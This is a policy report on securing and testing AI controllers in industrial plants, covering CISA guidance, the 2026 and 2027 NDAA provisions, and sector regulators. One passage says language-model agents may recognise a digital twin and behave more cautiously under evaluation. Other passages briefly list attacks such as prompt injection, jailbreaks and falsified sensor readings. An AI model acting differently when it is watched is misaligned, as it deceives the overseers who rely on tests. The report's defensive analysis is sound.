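CISA is firmer about language models, warning that "AI such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because LLMs can invent plausible but false information. The phrase "such as" makes it unclear whether the warning also covers a learned valve controller, which produces no text but can still be unreliable.

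### When the AI hands back control

CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control, for example when the AI's performance or safety falls below an acceptable level. They also tell operators to add the AI's possible failures, and ways to bypass or replace it, to their safety and incident-response procedures, and to ask vendors for the ability to switch AI features off.

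CISA does not explain how to choose a threshold. Suppose a tank must stay below 90 °C, a bad command can heat it by 0.5 °C a minute, and the conventional controller needs eight minutes to stop the rise. The handover must happen by

$$90-0.5\times8=86\ ^\circ\mathrm{C}$$

If the sensor can read 1 °C too low, the threshold should be 85 °C. An attacker could falsify the reading by much more, so the trigger also needs a sensor that the attacker is unlikely to control. CISA's advice to use alternative sensors could help, though it appears in the passages on human intervention and staff training, not in the one on fallback thresholds.

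Manual fallback also depends on people who can still run the plant. CISA warns that heavy use of AI may erode staff's manual skills, and recommends training them to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). This suggests that many organisations could not rely on manual control for long, though the figure is not specific to plants with AI.

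In May 2026, CISA advised operators to prepare to run safely for weeks to months while cut off from outside networks, according to POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift*. The advice is not specific to AI, but a controller that runs in a vendor's cloud would be unavailable during such a period, so its fallback would have to last just as long.

### A separate identity in the logs

CISA recommends recording the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines. If an AI controller sends commands through an operator's account, investigators may not be able to tell whether the AI or the operator opened a valve.

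The same problem can arise when a person carries out the AI's advice. During the six-month review at Yokkaichi, operators typed the recommendations they accepted into the control system, so the command log alone might have made those decisions look entirely like their own. Engineers would need to record the original recommendation as well as the final command.

If an attacker falsified the readings, even a complete log would show false inputs followed by an apparently sensible decision. Comparing the log with separately stored readings from a protected sensor would help investigators find the discrepancy.

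### Missing standards and uncertain certification

CISA acknowledges that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing. It lists three documents from the European standards body ETSI, which cover the security of AI models and systems, baseline security requirements and the data supply chain. Operators have to judge whether these apply to an industrial plant.

CISA also warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure. It offers no alternative route to certification, so independent protection remains important if engineers cannot establish a safety integrity level for a neural network. Tools that explain an AI's decisions may help with audits, but CISA considers it an open question whether they are good enough for operational technology.

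### Stricter advice for language-model agents

In spring 2026, CISA, NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued stricter advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which focuses on agents built around language models. The agencies recommend using such agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Changing a reactor setpoint would hardly count as one, so under this advice the reactor agent that Vyas and colleagues tested would be unsuitable for a real plant, even with a twin checking its proposals.

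This newer guidance mainly concerns office IT and refers readers to the December 2025 principles for governing AI in operational technology. It does not set the same limit for other learned controllers, such as the one at Yokkaichi.

The guidance also recommends that developers test agents in an isolated environment before production and use red teams, which act as attackers to look for harmful behaviour. Developers should test agents at different levels of autonomy and repeat evaluations throughout development. Operators should expand an agent's permissions gradually and reduce them after failures. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the guidance as calling for human approval "where the cost of error is high", such as for system resets.

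ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that language-model agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, and this applies directly to tests in a digital twin. An agent might recognise a twin because the readings are unusually clean or the simulation pauses while the agent processes them, and then act more cautiously than it would in the plant. Testers could add realistic noise and delays, then compare the agent's proposals in the twin with those it makes from live readings without permission to act.

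Each agent should also have its own cryptographic identity, so that the logs record its actions under a separate name. It should not have permission to alter the logs, because otherwise a compromised agent could erase evidence of its actions.

### Choices left to the operator

The 2025 principles tell operators what to consider but leave many of the decisions that determine how strong a test is:

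| Advice | What the operator still has to decide |
|---|---|
| Move from simple tests to more realistic ones | How closely the simulation must match the plant |
| Enter production after sufficient testing | How many runs to make and what counts as a pass |
| Update threat models for AI attacks | Which attacks to test and what the attacker knows |
| Set thresholds for fallback | The limits, sensors and time allowed for handover |
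| Carry out security audits or obtain proof from the vendor | Whether anyone independent checks the results |

Two waterworks could therefore follow the same advice but test their controllers very differently. One might test its pump controller against random sensor noise in a simple simulator, then connect the real PLC and start a trial. The other might measure the simulator's errors, search for the most damaging false readings and repeat the search after retraining. The first waterworks could still reasonably claim to have followed the guidance, even though random noise can do far less damage than the worst attack, as the 41-input example showed.

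The lack of an independent tester matters especially when the vendor supplies both the controller and the evidence that it is safe. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend regular third-party reviews of systems with extensive permissions, but this advice is voluntary too. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that in October 2026 CISA and NSA advised developers of the most advanced AI models to use independent external auditors. That voluntary advice concerns the developers' own test environments and does not provide a waterworks with an auditor for its pump controller.

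### Flexible advice or fixed requirements

Industrial plants are too varied for one detailed test to suit them all. Sectors differ in how much delay they can accept and in which state is safe after a failure. A simulator error that is tolerable for a heating network could be dangerous for a reactor close to runaway. Agencies from seven countries would also have struggled to write a common rule for operators with different regulators and legal duties.

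A fixed list of attacks could even give false confidence, because developers might train their controllers to resist the listed attacks and leave others untested, as happened in some adversarial training experiments. Flexible advice lets testers add new attacks without waiting for the agencies to revise a document.

In CyberScoop's *New cybersecurity guidance paves the way for AI in critical infrastructure*, Diana Kelley, chief information security officer of Noma Security, welcomes the guidance as a pragmatic way to use AI while preserving safety. She suggests that operators begin by finding out where they already use AI and how they would check its output. She also thinks the guidance treats AI as an adviser rather than a controller, but its advice on active systems is less strict than that.

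Operators need expertise to fill the gaps that flexible advice leaves, and CISA warns that OT staff may lack the skills to manage AI systems or correct their faults. A small water utility, for example, may not know how to search for adversarial inputs or judge a vendor's simulation. The guidance is voluntary and provides no money or staff to help it learn.

Many operators have not taken far simpler precautions. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Many of the affected devices had default passwords or none, or were connected to the internet when they should not have been. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, responded by asking CISA for binding security rules. Its proposal covers equipment owned by federal agencies and is not specific to AI.

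Binding rules would not be enough without enforcement. *Here’s how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026) reports that, according to government auditors, federal agencies have not met their existing OT security requirements.

A rule could require evidence without setting the same pass mark for every plant. The operator would record how far the simulation differed from measurements, which attacks the testers tried, what they assumed the attacker knew and who ran the tests. An outside engineer could then see that the first waterworks had tested only random noise. The 2025 guidance recommends logs of the AI's decisions but does not call for such a detailed test record.

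## What the National Defense Authorization Acts require

When Congress turns voluntary advice into legal duties for the armed forces, it usually does so through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy and authorises military spending. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the Act for fiscal year 2026. The Act's main sections on AI security and testing apply to at least some AI controllers on military bases and to the companies that supply them. None of those sections requires anyone to test a controller in a digital twin, and none binds a private utility that does no AI work for the Defense Department.

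### How an NDAA creates duties

Most sections of an NDAA are instructions to the Secretary of Defense, such as to write a policy or report to Congress by a certain date. They bind only the Defense Department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

The Department of Defense can impose requirements on companies through its purchasing. It adds a requirement to the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), its rulebook for contracts, and officials then put a matching clause into individual contracts. Only companies that sign a contract with that clause have to comply.

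Congress also uses NDAAs to change civilian law. *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, a summary of the 2026 Act by the law firm WilmerHale, describes one example. Section 8521 amends the Defense Production Act and directs the Treasury to update its limits on American investment in sensitive foreign technologies. Private investors must follow those limits even if they have no defence contract. Congress could regulate power companies in the same way, but the Act's AI sections do not.

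Some provisions carry a financial penalty for delay. Section 1509 limits the money available for a military command-and-control programme until the Secretary gives Congress a framework for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The sections on AI security, assessment and sandboxes have no such penalty. If the department misses a deadline in those sections, Congress can question officials or write a stricter provision the following year.

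Committee reports and explanatory statements accompany the Act but are not part of it. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, notes that House and Senate leaders negotiated the 2026 text without a formal conference committee. Section 5 therefore gives their joint explanatory statement the same effect as one from such a committee. The statement can help officials interpret a section of the Act, but it cannot add one. Committees also write "directive report language", in which they direct the department to carry out a study or give a briefing. Officials have good reason to comply, because the same committees write the next year's bill, but a company cannot break the law by ignoring this language.

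### Deadlines in the 2026 Act

The President signed the bill on 18 December 2025, according to the White House's *CONGRESSIONAL BILL S. 1071 SIGNED INTO LAW* (2025). It became Public Law 119-60, and its 180-day deadlines fell on 16 June 2026.

| Section | What the Defense Department must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Adopt a security policy for its AI systems | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report on its present AI security practices | 31 August 2026 |
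| 1513 | Write a security framework for the AI it acquires, then contract rules | None, but a status update by 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Complete a standard method for assessing AI models | 1 June 2027 |
| 1533 | Assess its major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |
| 1534 | Set up a task force on AI sandboxes | 1 April 2026 |
| 1534 | Brief Congress on the task force's goals | 1 August 2026 |

Even where a deadline has passed, the department may not have delivered the required report or briefing. These go to committees of Congress, and none of the four sections requires the department to publish them. Basumallik and colleagues looked for evidence of the AI Futures Steering Committee, which section 1535 required by 1 April 2026. As of 30 June, no public material showed whether it existed. They do not treat this as proof of a missed deadline, because the department had no duty to announce the committee.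 Senator Jim Banks had written to the Defense Secretary in March to ask for a briefing on it.

### Section 1512: a security policy for military AI

Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI and machine-learning systems. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI laws, contains no mention of, or exception for, operational technology, industrial control systems or digital twins. A controller trained by reinforcement learning is a machine-learning system, so the policy should apply if the department uses one in a base's heating plant. The policy less clearly applies to a predictive controller that relies only on engineers' equations, although such a controller could do the same job and act on the same false readings.

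The policy must deal with threats specific to AI, and the section lists seven. In a model serialization attack, someone hides malicious code in the file that stores a model, and the code runs when a computer loads the file. Model tampering means altering the model, and model extraction means copying it, for instance by studying its answers to many questions. Prompt injection and jailbreaks get a model to ignore its restrictions and mainly affect language models. The other two threats are data leakage and attacks through suppliers.

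The list does not include false sensor readings, even though they caused much of the damage in the chemical-plant and power-grid experiments without any change to the model.

The list is not exhaustive, and the policy must also set standards for testing and monitoring to protect AI systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". That phrase could reasonably cover a controller that someone misleads with a false temperature reading, but an official could also meet the requirement by checking who has access to the model's files, without testing the controller on bad data. This testing standard is the closest the section comes to requiring adversarial tests in a simulated plant, and the department decides how demanding it will be.

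The report due in August 2026 could help to identify AI controllers that nobody has tested in this way. It must describe gaps in the department's defences and the risks from both authorised and unauthorised AI software. Unauthorised software would include a model that a base engineer had connected to a cooling plant without approval. The section does not require a list of every AI system, though, so the department could complete the report without finding such a model.

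The term "data poisoning" appears in section 1513 of the Act, not section 1512. Summaries by the Congressional Research Service and WilmerHale both list it among the threats that the section 1512 policy must address, which can make section 1512 look broader than it is.

### Section 1513: security rules for contractors

Section 1513 is the main way the Act can affect a company that builds AI controllers. It requires the department to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices, then amend the DFARS, "or take other similar action", to make contractors follow them. Until the department does both, the section by itself sets no specific requirements for vendors.

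The definitions in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) determine who will have to comply. The rules cover an AI system "acquired by the Department of Defense", along with its source code, model weights and training data. They bind any organisation whose agreement with the department involves developing, deploying, storing or hosting such a system. A company that sells the department a learned controller for a chiller plant clearly qualifies. A subcontractor that trained the model but has no agreement with the department does not, so to bind it, the contract clause would have to require the main contractor to pass the duties on.

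The definition also covers "software used for evaluating the trustworthiness" of an AI system. A digital twin built to test a controller fits that description well. A contractor who builds such a twin may have to protect it like the controller itself, which would be useful because a stolen twin could reveal a lot to an attacker. The section does not require anyone to build a twin.

The framework must cover several risks that matter for a controller, including insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned data and adversarial tampering. It must also cover continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The section does not separately require testing of how an AI system affects physical equipment.

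The framework could still cover operational technology, because the department must draw on the NIST Special Publication 800 series as far as feasible, and that series includes NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*. The framework must also build on the department's existing programs, such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks how well contractors protect sensitive information. A contractor could do well in such a check and still supply a controller that reacts badly to a false pressure reading.

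How strictly the department treats a plant controller will depend on how it measures risk. The section gives priority to the most capable AI systems that are likely to interest attackers, and the strictest rules must give protection similar to that of national security systems. Security must also be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could do to national security. A small neural network that sets pump speeds would rank low by capability but could rank high by potential harm if its pumps cooled a command centre.

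The department must also weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development, and must fit the rules to what each contractor does. A company that only stores a model might have fewer duties than the one that trained it. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the department will give security enough weight. They cite Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy memo of 9 January 2026, which contains the line "speed wins", and suggest that Congress may have to press for a rigorous comparison of costs and benefits. Lawfare is more hopeful about cybersecurity, where it says Congress and the Pentagon seem to agree.

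### Section 1533: a common method of assessment

Section 1533 creates a team of senior officials, led by the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. The method must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and periods for validating models. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, so it could demand more evidence for a model that opens valves than for one that summarises documents.

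Congress did not set a passing standard, and Basumallik and colleagues see a good reason for that, since a standard in a statute can go out of date and is hard to change. They also think Congress should have given more guidance on terms such as "governance structures" and "use case-based risk", because their vagueness will make the team's progress hard to judge. For a plant controller, the team will have to answer the same questions about simulations and attacks that CISA left to operators.

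The department has to assess only "major" AI systems by January 2028. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) shows that a system must meet three conditions to count as major:

- It forms part of, or materially affects, an information system that the government rates as high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm.
- At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
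- It supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's other functions.

The 500-user threshold may exclude most plant controllers. Suppose an AI system controls the cooling for a base where 3,000 people work, and 20 operators and engineers have access to it. If only those 20 count as users, it is not a major system, regardless of how much damage it could do. If everyone who works in the cooled buildings counts, the system passes the threshold. The section does not define "user", but the narrower reading seems more natural, because people in a cooled building do not usually call themselves users of the chiller's control software.

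Basumallik and colleagues raise the same problem for AI systems in general. A powerful system in a highly consequential role may have very few users, and the section does not make clear how the department will assess it. They recommend that Congress ask about this. The team's method is supposed to cover all AI models that the department uses, so officials could voluntarily apply it to a plant controller.

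Timing is another weakness, because the first compulsory assessments are not due until about two years after the Act became law. A controller that retrained every day, like the one Luo and colleagues tested, would go through more than 700 versions in that time. One assessment at the end would cover only the latest version, so the validation periods in the team's method will matter a great deal for such systems.

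The department is also under pressure to buy AI more quickly. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Defense Secretary and intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to review their purchasing so they could bring in the most advanced models quickly. The standard method of assessment is not due until eight months later, and Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear how the department will coordinate the two. The memorandum is mainly relevant to language-model agents, since a pump controller does not need the most advanced model.

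By 1 January 2027, the section requires the Secretary to choose organisations within the department to lead on AI in particular fields, taking into account their expertise and their ability to set assessment standards. The Secretary could choose an engineering organisation that runs base utilities, and so understands industrial plants, to lead on AI controllers, but the section does not require this.

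### Which controllers the rules cover

The three sections have different effects depending on who owns the controller and what the department has bought:

| Situation | Security policy (1512) | Contractor rules (1513) | Compulsory assessment (1533) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The department buys an AI controller for a base cooling plant | Applies | Will apply to the vendor | Only if the system counts as major |
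| A contractor runs a base's waterworks with its own AI controller | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| A private utility uses AI on its own grid and sells power to a base | Does not apply | Will not apply to that controller | Does not apply |

The waterworks is a hard case because the department bought a service. If the contract requires only clean water at a certain pressure, the contractor can argue that the department never acquired the AI. That argument is weaker if the contract specifies the controller or later gives the department ownership of it. Officials could remove the doubt by writing security and testing requirements into the contract.

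The private utility's controller is the clearest gap in coverage for military missions. It could cut power to the base by opening the wrong breaker, with the same effect as if the department owned it. If the utility also hosted an AI system for the department under a separate agreement, section 1513 would cover that system but not the controller on the utility's own grid. Civilian power-sector rules may apply to the utility instead.

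### Section 1534: why an AI sandbox is not a simulated plant

Section 1534 creates a task force to coordinate AI sandboxes across the department. Under the legal definition in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025), a sandbox is a secure, isolated computing environment where people can experiment with, train on and test AI tools "without affecting operational systems". It must not require specialised technical knowledge to operate.

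The definition does not require a model of physical equipment. Without such a model, an engineer could still put a chiller controller into a sandbox and enter a supply-water temperature of 46 °F, one degree above the limit. If the controller responds with a lower setpoint, the engineer can check that the response arrives on time and in the right format. The engineer can also see what happens when a reading is missing. But the sandbox cannot calculate how the lower setpoint would change the water temperature, so the engineer has to enter the next reading as well.

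In a simulated plant, the lower setpoint would cool the water and change the next reading. An error could then build up over many steps, or the controller could overcorrect and make the temperature swing. A sandbox without a plant model cannot reproduce these failures, including the pressure oscillations in Smith's experiments, because the controller's actions have no effect on its next reading.

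Engineers can run a plant simulator inside a sandbox, which keeps the test away from real equipment while the simulator supplies the physics. A digital twin fits the definition less easily because it has a data link to the plant. A one-way link out of the plant would avoid affecting operational systems, but an official would still have to decide whether the sandbox was "isolated". Hardware-in-the-loop tests may need a separate facility because they use real controllers and wiring as well as a computing environment.

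The section's emphasis on ease of use also suits other kinds of AI better than plant controllers. Basumallik and colleagues welcome the attention to staff with little technical skill, who need somewhere to try new tools and make mistakes. They could learn a lot about a language model in an afternoon. But testing a plant controller requires knowledge of the plant, and without it they might not notice that a simulated tank fills faster than its pump allows.

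The task force must look for common requirements, list existing sandboxes and, where possible, simplify the approvals that each part of a sandbox needs before it can operate. It has no explicit duty to decide when an AI system is ready to leave the sandbox. Basumallik and colleagues would like the task force to plan for that step so that successful experiments reach users quickly. An AI controller should normally go through tests with real control hardware and a limited trial before any use across a base.

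### Section 1543 and infrastructure outside the base

Military missions depend on power, water and communications systems that the armed forces often do not own. "Defense critical infrastructure" covers the assets essential to those missions, including some owned by private utilities. Section 1543 requires the Defense Department to study how to make cyberattacks on this infrastructure more costly and less attractive to an adversary.

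WilmerHale describes a study of the economic, operational and strategic reasons attackers choose these targets. The study must propose measures such as resilience, redundancy and deterrence, and give Congress recommendations with timelines and the resources needed. A quotation published by AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, puts more emphasis on using "the full spectrum of military operations" to raise an attacker's costs.

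Resilience would help whether or not an attack involved AI. A second power line to a base would be equally useful if an intruder misled an AI controller or opened a breaker directly. Deterrence, however, depends on identifying the attacker, which could be hard if false readings had led a controller to make a decision that looked like an ordinary mistake.

The study may recommend that utilities test their AI controllers, but it cannot require them to. Congress would have to pass another law, or the department would have to negotiate the tests into its contracts for power and water. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the bill would also have placed a duty on the Pentagon, by requiring a strategy for protecting defense critical infrastructure from cyberattacks (Friedman, 2025, *Senate bill features strategy on protecting defense critical infrastructure from cyberattacks*).

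Two other provisions should improve the department's knowledge of the infrastructure it depends on. Section 1545 requires a yearly report on the work of the department's Mission Assurance Coordination Board, including cybersecurity risks. Mission assurance means making sure that the assets a military mission needs keep working. The Act also gives the department about a year to list critical infrastructure that relies on materials or components linked to a "foreign entity of concern", according to The Record. The list could show where suspect parts are used, but not how an AI controller would respond to false readings from them.

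### Supplier bans, red teams and NSA guidance

Section 1532 could affect a controller's design before testing begins. It bars the department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, the related company High Flyer, or suppliers in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. WilmerHale says contractors may not use these tools either. A company that built a language-model supervisor for a plant on a military base using a DeepSeek model would therefore have to replace the model or rely on a waiver, which the Secretary can grant case by case for research, testing and some national security work.

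The ban extends the approach of the 2019 NDAA, which effectively stopped the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Compliance with the ban is easier to check than compliance with a requirement for robust behaviour, because an inspector only has to establish where the model came from. However, a controller from an approved supplier can still fail when its readings are false.

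Section 1507 protects some of the groups that could look for such failures. The department may not eliminate certain red teams and other cyber assessment groups that support operational testing unless it first gives Congress a specified certification. The section does not direct these groups to test AI controllers.

Section 6601 requires the director of the NSA to develop guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. WilmerHale says the NSA will share classified and unclassified versions with research and private-sector organisations. A utility could use the guidance to protect a controller's model and training data. Like CISA's advice on AI in operational technology, the guidance would be voluntary for a company with no separate legal duty to follow it.

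### The bills for fiscal year 2027

The House bill for fiscal year 2027 is H.R. 8800. Members introduced it on 13 May 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), and the House passed it in July. The vote was 216 to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate's bill is S. 4784. Neither bill had become law by late November.

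Several proposals have some connection to AI controllers or the plants they might run. Some come from the House subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation, in its text of May 2026, two months before the House vote.

| Proposal | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Section 213 | House subcommittee bill text | A directory of test facilities and possible regional test centres |
| Section 1501 | House subcommittee bill text | Reporting of AI incidents and vulnerabilities |
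| Section 1512 | House subcommittee bill text | Faster approval of AI on the department's shared platforms |
| Section 1513 | House subcommittee bill text | Policy on autonomous weapons and AI that influences the use of force |
| Study of legacy software | Proposed report language | Replacing vulnerable old software as AI-assisted attacks increase |
| Section 314 | Senate committee bill text | Grid resiliency and energy redundancy |

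Sections 1512 and 1513 of the House bill are new proposals and do not amend the 2026 sections with the same numbers. The subcommittee's summaries do not mention digital twins or industrial control systems.

The incident-reporting programme would probably be the most useful of these for a base with an AI controller. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a system to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department. It would cover problems found in testing as well as in operation. If engineers at one base found that a false tank reading defeated both a controller and its fallback, they could warn other bases with the same product. The programme would help in this way only if someone ran that test.

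Section 213 could make such tests easier to arrange. It would create a digital directory of facilities for testing weapon systems and "innovative technologies", including sites that belong to universities, companies and local governments. A university's water-treatment testbed might qualify. Officials choosing locations for regional test centres would have to consider whether the area was suitable for simulating realistic threats and environmental conditions. The proposal would help contractors and the department find a facility, but would not require them to use one.

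The proposed section 1512 would speed up the security approval and deployment of AI on the department's enterprise platforms, which serve many users. It would probably not cover a controller running on a PLC in a boiler house, but it could cover a language-model agent that advises boiler operators from one of those platforms. Faster approval would then leave less time to test the agent's advice against a simulated boiler.

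The proposed section 1513 would require the department to set rules for testing, human involvement, auditability and the rapid revalidation of systems after changes. A plant controller that retrains needs the same kind of repeated revalidation. But the proposal covers autonomous weapons and AI that influences decisions about the use of force, so it would not apply to an ordinary heating or water plant.

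The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI EN BLOC 1*, a package of amendments, includes report language from Representative Salud Carbajal on legacy software. The department would assess how to release new code securely and modernise vulnerable old programs as AI makes cyberattacks easier. Officials could reasonably include industrial control systems in the assessment, because old software is common in industrial plants and replacing it may require a shutdown. The package also proposes a three-year Army pilot of automated tools that protect the data of AI systems. These tools might detect that someone had accessed a controller's training records, but they would not show how the controller behaves.

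Section 314 of the Senate bill is about the resilience of the power supply. Bill Sponsor also lists a section 315, headed "Mandatory grid impact and infrastructure power requirements for enhanced use leases". Enhanced use leases let outside organisations use military land. Both headings are about having enough dependable electricity, not about the software that controls it. Basumallik and colleagues name autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities as subjects of the 2027 bills. This list also suggests that AI in infrastructure was not a leading concern.

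*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. The November 2026 elections then made the bill's future less certain. *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026) reports that Democrats were about to take control of both chambers and that total defence spending was the hardest point to settle. On 28 November, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026) reported that Congress was still negotiating the final version. The negotiators can change or drop any of these proposals. If they do not finish before the new Congress meets in January 2027, both bills lapse and the new Congress will have to start again.

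## Rules for civilian operators of critical infrastructure

A private utility or city waterworks that does no AI work for the Defense Department has no AI security duties under the NDAAs, and CISA's advice on AI is voluntary. The rules that bind it are mostly older ones on safety and cybersecurity, and they vary by sector. As of 2025, none of the main federal rules mentioned AI, but several apply to an AI controller because they cover any significant change to a plant's equipment or software. Agencies revise the details often, so an operator needs to check the current text.

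| Sector | Main federal rules | Does a new controller trigger a review? | Prescribed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transmission | Grid reliability standards | Yes, of its effect on cybersecurity | At the most important control centres, but only of security controls |
| Nuclear power | Reactor safety and cybersecurity rules | Yes | Verification of safety-related software |
| Chemicals | Process safety standard | Yes, unless it replaces like with like | None, though a safety review may have to come before start-up |
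| Pipelines | Security directives and control-room rules | Partly | Checks of security measures, operator displays and manual operation |
| Drinking water | Risk and resilience assessments | No, but an assessment is due every five years | None |

### The electricity grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. City-owned utilities must follow them too. The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards deal mainly with cybersecurity and cover any computer system whose loss or misuse could harm the grid's reliable operation within 15 minutes. An AI controller that changes voltage setpoints would normally meet that condition, but a program that suggests next month's maintenance would not.

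At larger sites, staff must authorise and record changes to the software on these systems, then check that the change has not weakened protections such as access controls and malware defences. Control centres with the highest impact rating must also test the change beforehand where technically feasible. If they use a separate test environment, they must record how it differs from the real one and how they allowed for the differences.

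That record resembles what a careful engineer would write about a twin's model gap, but the test only checks that the security controls still work. A new controller could pass with every password and firewall rule in place and still raise the voltage dangerously when someone falsifies a reading. The CIP standards do not require anyone to connect the controller to a simulated grid.

The rules are also unclear about retraining. The recorded configuration includes installed software and its version, so if a vendor replaces a model's weights without changing the program or version number, a utility might not record a change even though the controller now behaves differently.

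Other NERC standards apply regardless of which software a utility uses. Transmission operators must keep the grid within its operating limits, so a utility remains responsible if its AI overloads a line. The people who run the grid in real time must hold a NERC certificate, so the utility cannot leave its control room unstaffed.

### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires reactor owners to protect the digital systems that support safety, security and emergency response from cyberattack. Under a separate rule, an owner can change the plant without the NRC's approval only if the change stays within set criteria. A change needs a licence amendment if, for example, it could cause a kind of accident that the plant's safety analysis has not considered.

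This criterion suits a learned controller well, because it makes engineers look for new kinds of failure as well as more frequent ones. But if nobody can list the combinations of readings that a neural network handles badly, the owner will struggle to show that it creates no new kind of accident. Software with a safety function must also undergo formal verification and testing, which developers designed for programs with written requirements. An office AI system that only schedules maintenance would face much less scrutiny.

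The NRC has done more preparatory work on AI than the other regulators described here. Its strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 includes a scale of autonomy, from systems that offer insights to people to systems that make decisions without them. In 2024, it published principles on AI with the British and Canadian nuclear regulators. Neither document is binding. An executive order of May 2025 required the commission to revise its regulations as a whole, so the details of the older rules may change.

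### Chemical plants

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) process safety management standard covers sites that hold more than set quantities of dangerous chemicals. Before such a site changes its process technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must follow a written procedure called management of change. Staff must consider the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety, and someone must authorise it. Workers whose jobs it affects need training before start-up. If the change is large enough to alter the plant's process safety information, the site also needs a safety review before restarting.

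Replacing a PID loop with a neural network clearly counts as a change. Retraining the network is harder to classify, because the standard exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning a part that meets the same design specification. A retrained network may have the same inputs, outputs and limits as the old one, so an employer could argue that it meets the same specification, even though it may respond quite differently to an unusual set of readings.

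The employer must also analyse the hazards of the process, including the consequences if its controls fail, and update the analysis at least every five years. A good team would ask what happens when the controller receives a false pressure reading. But the standard prescribes no test for this, and a team without machine-learning experience might accept the vendor's average error as sufficient evidence. OSHA expects employers to follow generally accepted engineering practice for their equipment, but that helps little where no accepted practice exists for testing learned controllers.

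The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has related rules on chemical accidents that could harm people outside the site. These rules can also apply to a waterworks that stores a large amount of chlorine gas.

### Pipelines and water systems

After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration issued security directives to the pipeline companies it considers critical. These companies must separate their industrial networks from their office networks, control access, monitor for intrusions and regularly assess whether these measures work. The measures make it harder for an attacker to reach an AI controller, but they don't show what the controller would do if an attacker reached it.

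Pipeline safety rules deal more directly with operation. When a company makes changes that affect safety, it must check that the values on control-room displays match the equipment in the field. It must also test its communication plan for manual operation every year. Few of the other rules are as clear about returning to manual control when automation fails, and the yearly test would be useful whether the automation was a neural network or a PID loop.

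Drinking-water systems have the lightest duties. A community system that serves more than 3,300 people must assess its risks and resilience, including its electronic and automated systems and their security. It must review the assessment every five years and certify each review to the EPA, but need not submit the assessment. Installing an AI controller does not require a new assessment. In 2023, the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems, then withdrew the instruction after several states and water associations challenged it in court.

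### Montana's law

Montana has a law, Senate Bill 212, specifically about AI that controls critical infrastructure. Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). It took effect immediately.

The duty takes up one paragraph, which the state has published as the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025). When a critical AI system controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility, the deployer must develop a reasonable risk management policy. The deployer is whoever uses the system, whether a person, a company or another organisation. The policy has to take account of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an international standard or another recognised framework. (The law gives the number of the international standard as ISO/IEC 4200. This looks like a misprint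 for ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI.)

The Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025), which lawmakers first wrote for a law on trespassing, include chemical factories, water treatment works, pump stations, power stations, electrical control centres, refineries, many pipelines, dams and military installations.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is less clear about which controllers it covers. It defines an AI system as one based on machine learning, so a predictive controller that uses only engineers' equations is outside the law, even if it moves the same valve as a machine-learning controller. A machine-learning system counts as critical only if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, "a consequential decision", which the Act does not define.

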